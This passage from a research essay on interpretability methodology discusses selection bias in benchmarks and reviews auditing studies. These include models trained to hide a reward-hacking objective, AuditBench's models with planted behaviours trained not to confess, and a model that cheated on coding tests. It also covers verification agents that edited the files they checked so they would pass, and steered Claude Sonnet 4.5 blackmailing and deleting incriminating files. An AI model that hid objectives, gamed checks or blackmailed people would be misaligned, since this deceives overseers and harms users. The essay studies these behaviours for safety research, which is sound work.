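Chanin then scored SAEs repeatedly during training. A sensible metric should generally rise as an SAE learns, but with 500 latents switched off, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell. With the standard 10 switched off, the spurious correlation removal score still fell for two of the four SAEs.

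He also trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs, three times each, to imitate the comparisons that researchers usually make. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly distinguished the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. Reconstruction clearly distinguishes slightly different designs while most of the alternatives don't, which helps explain why SAE researchers relied on it for so long.

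Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could check each metric against the truth. Sparse probing did fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 between its scores and how closely the SAEs matched the true directions. Targeted probe perturbation showed almost no correlation at its standard setting (−0.03). The correlation for spurious correlation removal was 0.65 with 10 latents switched off, but −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 switched off, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

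Chanin advises researchers to stop using those two metrics. Matryoshka SAEs had won on five metrics, including these two, and their lead on the other three still stands. A large lead on spurious correlation removal may also be meaningful when few latents are switched off. But the correlation of 0.65 was fragile, ranging from 0.90 to −0.10 on variations of the same artificial data.

The more reliable metrics test when a latent activates, but not the direction that a researcher would use to steer the model. When Chanin shuffled the directions in an SAE's decoder, so that each latent pointed somewhere arbitrary, the SAE's scores for sparse probing and readability didn't change. RAVEL did detect the shuffling, and one of its scores was also among the least noisy, but Chanin couldn't check it against ground truth because artificial activations don't represent the cities or languages that RAVEL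 tests.

### Tuning to a public test

Anyone can download SAEBench and run it as often as they like, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest using it to tune training settings. But a team that tries many settings and keeps the best is again selecting after seeing the results, though now it selects versions of its method instead of tasks.

Suppose a team trains ten SAEs that are equally good and scores each of them once. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On targeted probe perturbation with 50 latents, where the standard deviation is 0.021, the best SAE would appear to gain

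1.54 × 0.021 ≈ 0.032

which is about a third of the average score. The team could publish this as an improvement in perfectly good faith.

Running the winner again with new seeds would remove most of that gain, but it wouldn't reveal that a team had fitted its SAE to the benchmark's datasets. Spurious correlation removal uses only two datasets, so an SAE that happens to separate gender from profession could score very well without being good at separating concepts in general. Detecting this requires testing the SAE on concepts that weren't available during tuning. A benchmark's maintainers could keep some datasets secret for this, though they would then have to score other people's SAEs themselves.

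### A hidden objective and four teams

In an auditing game, the auditors' colleagues plant something in a model and keep secret what it is, rather than withholding data. The auditors therefore can't pick a problem that they already know their tool can solve.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second system that scores their answers. The researchers trained a model to do whatever reward models would score highly, including by exploiting supposed flaws in the scoring, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective.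 The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find it.

This result doesn't establish that auditors need to see inside a model. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The teams with access also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from the result which advantage mattered.

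The training data may have mattered a great deal. In this game, semantic search of the training data proved a good alternative to SAEs, and Marks concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised.

Semantic search works only if the auditors have the training data and the data contain something recognisable. In this game, the auditors had the data, which included documents the researchers had used to teach the model about reward models' mistakes. An outside auditor of a commercial model seldom sees its training data. Even a company's own auditors may find nothing to search for if a bad objective emerged gradually from rewards on ordinary tasks. Supplying the data therefore made the game easier than many real audits would be, so the success of semantic search is weaker evidence that auditors could manage without interpretability in those audits.

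Google DeepMind considers such games good proxy tasks because they test whether researchers can understand what is going on inside a model. But it leaves models built for the purpose off its list of good starting points for open-ended research, because they are artificial enough that a team could end up studying quirks that no ordinary model shares. It accepts that projects using these models can be valuable, but expects a more convincing explanation of each project's purpose.

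### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A game with human auditors is also hard to repeat. It needs people with time to play, and they can't play again once they know the answer, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench*. *AuditBench* therefore replaces them with an AI agent that starts each game with no information about the answer, and uses 56 models instead of one.

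The 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One trained the models to imitate evasive answers. The other also penalised confessions, and it made the models harder to audit.

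The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. The team ran every combination of tool and model 16 times.

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools use its internals. Some black-box tools had a second version in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the investigator.

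| What the investigator had | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

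Honesty steering was the worst white-box tool. It often made models report faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads. SAEs helped little overall.

The white-box tools' success depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On the models with stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. A benchmark containing only the first group would have made looking inside models seem worthwhile, and researchers might have chosen that group innocently because it was the easiest to make or the most familiar. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tests built around a single training method could create false confidence. Nobody knows which method produces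 models most like a future model with bad aims of its own.

The best black-box tool, completing raw text with a helper, also worked much better on some models than on others. It found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned to produce such documents. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

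SAEs did clearly help with one task, which was to discover that a model was biased against regulation of AI. The investigator's success rate rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 when it could see which latents were active. But this was one of 12 models that the researchers had set aside for developing their tools, so it isn't an independent test of the SAE tool. With three other tools, two of them black-box, the investigator found the bias in 14 or 15 runs.

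The comparison may still understate what white-box tools can do. SAEs and two similar tools read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, whereas the investigator could give the helper model a hint about what to look for. Some of the black-box tools' advantage may therefore come from better prompts. A fairer test would also let the helper write prompts for the SAE.

The investigator also didn't always use what it saw. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the expected tests. The model's SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have understood the clue. In another auditing game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

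Marks and others at Anthropic who have worked on interpretability tools helped build the benchmark. They are unlikely to have chosen these tasks to make white-box tools look bad, so the result is more convincing than it would be from people who favour black-box methods.

A shared set of models is also useful to people developing new auditing methods, who would otherwise test those methods on behaviours they had planted themselves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out a planted behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. It leaves comparison with other auditing methods to future work.

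### Rerunning finished research

Most interpretability papers will go on using tasks that their authors chose, and reviewers seldom have time to run the code. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried giving that job to AI agents. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and works through a checklist of yes-or-no questions. It does three things:

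1. It compares the plan, the code and the conclusions with one another.
2. It runs the code, then has a fresh agent repeat the experiment without seeing the original report. Another agent compares the two sets of results and allows a difference of up to 5%.
3. It tests whether the finding also holds on a new model or new data, and whether any new method works on a similar task.

The system was tested on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half pursuing open questions. The other ten were published projects by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors went through the same checklist by hand, one author per project, and took 2.2 hours on average.

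The system found 67 of the 87 problems the human reviewers had found, and 51 they had missed. In one project, an agent claimed that its evidence "strongly supports" its explanation of a circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. One published project lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check on reproducibility. This figure overstates the problem, because a project failed a check if any of three runs of the system failed it, and many of the failures were programming errors that the original agent had corrected a few steps later. Early versions of the system sometimes edited the files they were supposed to check so that the files would pass, and the system still tends to give a pass when a question is ambiguous.

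One of its findings is close to a case of task selection. An AI agent had studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66. The rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Using fewer examples made the result look worse here, but the same check could catch a researcher who reported only a flattering subset, if the full dataset was still in her files.

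It would probably not catch our researcher, since her results on threats could pass every rerun. The checklist doesn't cover how many tasks she tried, and it checks the code only against the final version of the plan. For research by people, Bai and colleagues take the plan from the paper, so if the paper mentioned only threats, the plan would too.

The test on new data is also easier to pass than it sounds. The agent may make up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one example is enough. If any success counts, a finding that holds in only 30% of new cases would pass a single run with probability

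1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Bai and colleagues require a pass in all three runs, which would reduce this to about 28% if the runs were independent. An agent that has to find one case where a result holds is itself choosing a favourable task.

Selection should be easier to detect in research by AI agents. Bai and colleagues collect the agent's final report and the instructions a person gave it, and check whether the agent's plan keeps the goal of those instructions. If the instructions named twenty kinds of request and the plan covered one, the system could detect the mismatch. For human researchers, a preregistered plan could take the place of the instructions. An agent that compared our researcher's code with that plan would find nineteen comparisons missing.

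## Exploratory work and tasks found afterwards

Our researcher can register a plan because she already knows what she wants to claim. In many discoveries, though, somebody notices something odd inside a model, spends weeks working out what it is, and only afterwards can say what it might be good for. The most serious objection to requiring researchers to fix their tasks in advance is that it would discourage this kind of work.

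### Discoveries nobody planned

In a comment on Google DeepMind's case for task-driven research, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that thinking about impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs steers people away from important science. He thought it was nearly impossible to identify in advance a theory of change (an account of how the work will matter) for the biggest breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented their theories.

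Interpretability has smaller examples of exploratory work that proved useful later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, with improving a rival family of model designs. It also mentions register tokens, which improved image models. Its author has watched several unfashionable topics become central to AI, and worries about steering people away from the next one.

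Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for a policy of following curiosity, though, because Ngo picked them knowing how their work turned out. To judge that policy, we'd also need to count the curious people whose work led nowhere. One reply to Ngo asserted that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, but it gave no count either. Google DeepMind concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and that its own team disagrees about how much of it there should be. It still expects researchers to do too much undirected research, because they enjoy it.

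Ngo's argument is also about whether anyone can foresee how a discovery will be used, while a test is a way to find out whether the discovery is true. Darwin didn't have to foresee modern medicine to say what observations would count against natural selection. Someone could agree with everything Ngo says about exploration and still want to test a claim once there is one.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, calls open-ended exploration "disproportionately effective at producing breakthroughs" in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), but he thinks a field also needs good feedback. His goal is to understand neural networks fully, and he gets feedback from internal metrics. For example, researchers can write explanations of when a model's features activate, replace the real activations with ones simulated from those explanations, and check whether the model still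 works.

According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest metrics researchers can think of, so they use weaker metrics and try to work up to stricter ones. But he also points out that nobody wants to publish a result on a stricter metric if it looks no more impressive than earlier results on an easier one, which gives researchers an incentive to choose the easier metric. His remedy is for the field to value rigour more.

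*The pragmatic interpretability trap* predicts that the interpretability research that survives will be whatever improved a metric, even if it taught nobody anything about the model. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and methods that do so have to compete with methods that don't. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text but may describe things that aren't in the activations. The danger to basic research is real, but the example also shows why understanding needs an outside check. A fluent translation feels like understanding, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether it matches the activations.

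### Time limits and late tasks

For exploratory projects, Google DeepMind recommends starting where useful phenomena are likely to turn up, such as in reasoning models or real cases of deception. Researchers then follow their curiosity for a fixed period, stopping every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would show the insight is real, and they may fit the task to the insight. If they can't find one, they should move on or allow themselves one extension of fixed length.

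The team calls its two-week target ambitious and accepts that slow experiments need longer. The final check has to include a prediction about behaviour, not just about latents.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works with less structure, according to Google DeepMind's account. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but of little help during the work. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found that the direction along which their data varied most seemed to act as an "assistant vector". Only then could they ask a testable question, such as whether holding that vector at a high value makes a model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before they reached that point.

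Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because it has unusually good taste and early access to new frontier models, where almost everything is unexplored. It doubts that many of its readers have these advantages. When its own team studied training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro, it found the work much less productive before it had a goal in mind.

Time limits keep researchers from wasting months, but they don't improve the evidence. A team can try many tasks in two weeks and report only the one that worked.

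### Whether a late task can be evidence

Someone who distrusts post hoc tasks could argue as follows:

1. Success on a task supports an insight only if the insight could have failed.
2. A researcher who chooses the task after having the insight will choose one on which it succeeds.
3. So the insight could not have failed the task she chose.
4. Therefore its success is no evidence for it.

Premise 1 is right, but premise 2 treats having an insight as the same thing as knowing how it will score. The argument applies in full if our researcher already has the scores for threats when she chooses threats as her task. But if she has an idea about what a latent does, designs an experiment to test it, and only then runs the experiment, the result may well not support her idea. Google DeepMind advises only that researchers may fit the task to the insight, which covers both situations.

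Premise 2 could still hold if she keeps trying experiments until one succeeds, but even then a success is some evidence. In the earlier example of a hard task, a method succeeds 60% of the time if the insight is real and 5% of the time if it's an illusion. Suppose the researcher tries several such tasks, whose results are independent, and reports only that one succeeded. The last column is for a reader who started at even odds and knows how many tasks she tried.

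| Tasks tried | At least one success if the insight is real | At least one success if it's an illusion | Reader's confidence that it's real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| 3 | 94% | 14% | 87% |
| 10 | over 99% | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99% | 64% | 61% |

The reader learns far more from the complete results. If exactly one of the ten tasks succeeded, the odds become about 200 to 1 against the insight, because a real one should have led to about six successes. This assumes a real insight would help equally with all ten tasks. The same success can therefore support the insight or count heavily against it, depending on the other nine results.

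### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory gets more support from results it predicted than from results its authors already knew. The second case is called accommodation.

John Worrall argues that evidence known before a theory was proposed can still support it, provided the evidence is "use-novel", meaning that it wasn't used to construct the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, and Einstein's general relativity explained the extra shift in 1915. On Worrall's view, this more than fifty-year-old result supported general relativity because Einstein hadn't set any part of the theory to produce the right figure. A researcher who tunes a vector until a model refuses more questions can't then offer the refusals as evidence that the vector means something.

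Peter Lipton argued that one reason to suspect accommodation is that scientists who already know a result may bend the theory, or the assumptions around it, to fit, which they can't do if they don't know the result. Whether the theory came before or after they knew the result is then mainly a clue to whether anybody fudged, and readers need the clue because fudging is hard to see in a finished theory.

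Patrick Maher was more interested in what a prediction shows about the method behind it. In 1988 he imagined a person who predicts 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. We would trust her prediction for the hundredth, because her success suggests that she has a reliable way of predicting tosses. Someone who watches 99 tosses, writes them down and adds a guess for the hundredth has an equally accurate list, but we have no reason to trust his guess.

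These views suggest asking whether the task's result shaped the hypothesis and how many tasks the researcher tried. Our researcher's hypothesis about threats came from her scores, so those scores can't test it. The number of tasks she tried also matters to anyone who would take the result as a reason to trust SAEs, much as it would matter if Maher's predictor were the best of a billion billion billion people guessing at random.

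### Latents for known entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied why language models make up facts about people and things they don't know. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each SAE latent they computed

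(share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

and the same thing the other way round for known entities. They looked for the latent whose lowest score across the four types of entity was highest, leaving out latents that were often active on random text. The winning "unknown" latent responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men".

The post hoc task was to change whether a model declines to answer. The team put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The model declined almost every time when they added the "unknown" latent's direction to its activations, and much less often than normal when they removed that direction from its weights.

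Google DeepMind notes that researchers could cheat at this task in many ways, such as by searching directly for a vector that affects refusals. It finds the result interesting because the search that produced it made no reference to refusal, which makes the result an example of use-novelty. The SAEs were also trained on the base model, before the extra training that teaches a chat model to refuse such questions.

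The experiment is good evidence that this direction affects refusals in the smaller model, but the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The push was also large, about twice the size of the activations, and adding the "known" latent reduced refusals only slightly.

Google DeepMind thinks the work mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good at discovering things. One success isn't enough to support that claim. Readers would need to know how many similar SAE searches found nothing, or found a latent that failed its first test.

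### The hybrid of base and reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through problems step by step before answering. According to Google DeepMind's simplified history of the project, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin began by comparing such models with the base models they came from, token by token. The big differences were mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and revisit an earlier step. When they supplied the "Wait", the base model could continue quite well. They guessed that base models can already backtrack and that reasoning models have learned when to do it.

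Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) then invented a task to test the guess: making a base model perform like a reasoning model with as little help as possible. In the hybrid described in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model also predicts each next token. When their predictions differ, a small SAE identifies which of 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step the reasoning model is taking, and the system adds a matching steering vector to the base model.

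The measure of success is the share of the gap that the hybrid closes:

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has closed 75% of the gap. Across three sets of maths problems, hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They closed only 11% for four models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, and about 20% for one model trained both ways.

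The team thought of this task after forming the hypothesis, but nobody could have known the result in advance, and the hypothesis mostly failed for the imitators. That failure makes the 76% more convincing, because it shows that the procedure doesn't close the gap for every pair of models. The team also trained three sets of vectors for each pair and chose between them using separate data before running the benchmarks, so the choice didn't inflate the scores.

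Venhoff and colleagues had to narrow their conclusion, and now say that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation adds new ones. This explanation needs its own test, because all four models trained purely by reinforcement learning come from one family, Open-Reasoner-Zero, and all four trained by imitation come from another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Any other difference between the families could produce the same pattern. A reinforcement-learning model from another developer would be a good test.

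*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector computed from a base model's activations made a reasoning model backtrack, but that neither this vector nor one from the reasoning model did so in the base model. The hybrid's vectors may work better because Venhoff and colleagues optimised them to change the base model's output. It is harder to say whether the optimisation found an ability that was already there or partly supplied it.

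### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

According to Google DeepMind, the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with somebody wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. It turned out to blackmail more. The usual summary is that misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives a fuller picture. The researchers tried several vectors on three sets of scenarios:

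| Scenarios | Model said it was in a test, before steering | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial temptations to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most, 0–5% for most vectors |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% is therefore the highest result from the most responsive set of scenarios. Even without allowing for that selection, 8 cases out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Anthropic reported the weaker results alongside the strongest one, and other people selected the strongest one when they summarised the work. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the artificial temptations without steering.

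The effect is probably not noise. Steering with ten random SAE latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so strong steering isn't enough on its own to make the model misbehave.

But the random latents don't rule out the earlier confound, that the vectors also carry something about ethics and so cause the misbehaviour themselves. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts behind its contrasting pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but says it can't definitively rule it out. In one example, the steered model also deleted incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests steering may have damaged its reasoning somewhat.

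The financial crimes result is weak evidence against the vectors simply causing misbehaviour. If they did, steering should have produced some even in these scenarios, where the model rarely said it was in a test. It produced none, although the model may just not be inclined to misbehave in those scenarios. In an earlier version of the model, the relevant latents also predicted misbehaviour without any steering, but only weakly.

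Researchers could test the confound more directly on a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* mentions a project that trained models to act differently when someone is evaluating them. The vector would be working as intended if subtracting it made such a model behave exactly as it does in ordinary use, but it would be suspect if the model started misbehaving in ways nobody had trained into it.

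### Keeping exploration and confirmation apart

None of these projects could have registered its task on the first day, yet all of them produced useful findings. A sensible approach is for researchers to explore without restrictions, keep count of what they try, and then test the resulting claim on tasks they didn't use to form it.

Keeping count takes little effort. Our researcher could add a line to a file whenever she looks at a score, giving the date, task, method and rough result. She would include even a pilot run on ten prompts if she saw how it came out. When she publishes, she would report the total and the results, including those for tasks she dropped because they were boring. If her two weeks run out and she has no task to show for them, she can still leave behind a useful log.

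She could also set aside five of her twenty kinds of request, chosen at random, before she starts. With only five, and the variation assumed earlier, the 95% interval for her average result would extend about 2.5 points either side, so she could confirm only a large advantage. To confirm a smaller one, she would need new tasks and a registered plan.

New data are sometimes easy to get. Ferrando and colleagues tested their latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had expected, the "unknown" latents were more active on these songs and the "known" latents were less active. They couldn't have chosen the latents to suit these songs, which weren't in their original data.

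A team doesn't have to confirm everything itself before publishing. An exploratory paper can be valuable if it says it is exploratory, gives the number of tasks tried, and names a result that would count against its idea, so that others can look for it. The stricter standard should apply when people want to rely on the finding. For Sonnet 4.5, that would mean choosing one vector using the old scenarios, writing new scenarios, and reporting whatever rate of misbehaviour the vector produces in them.
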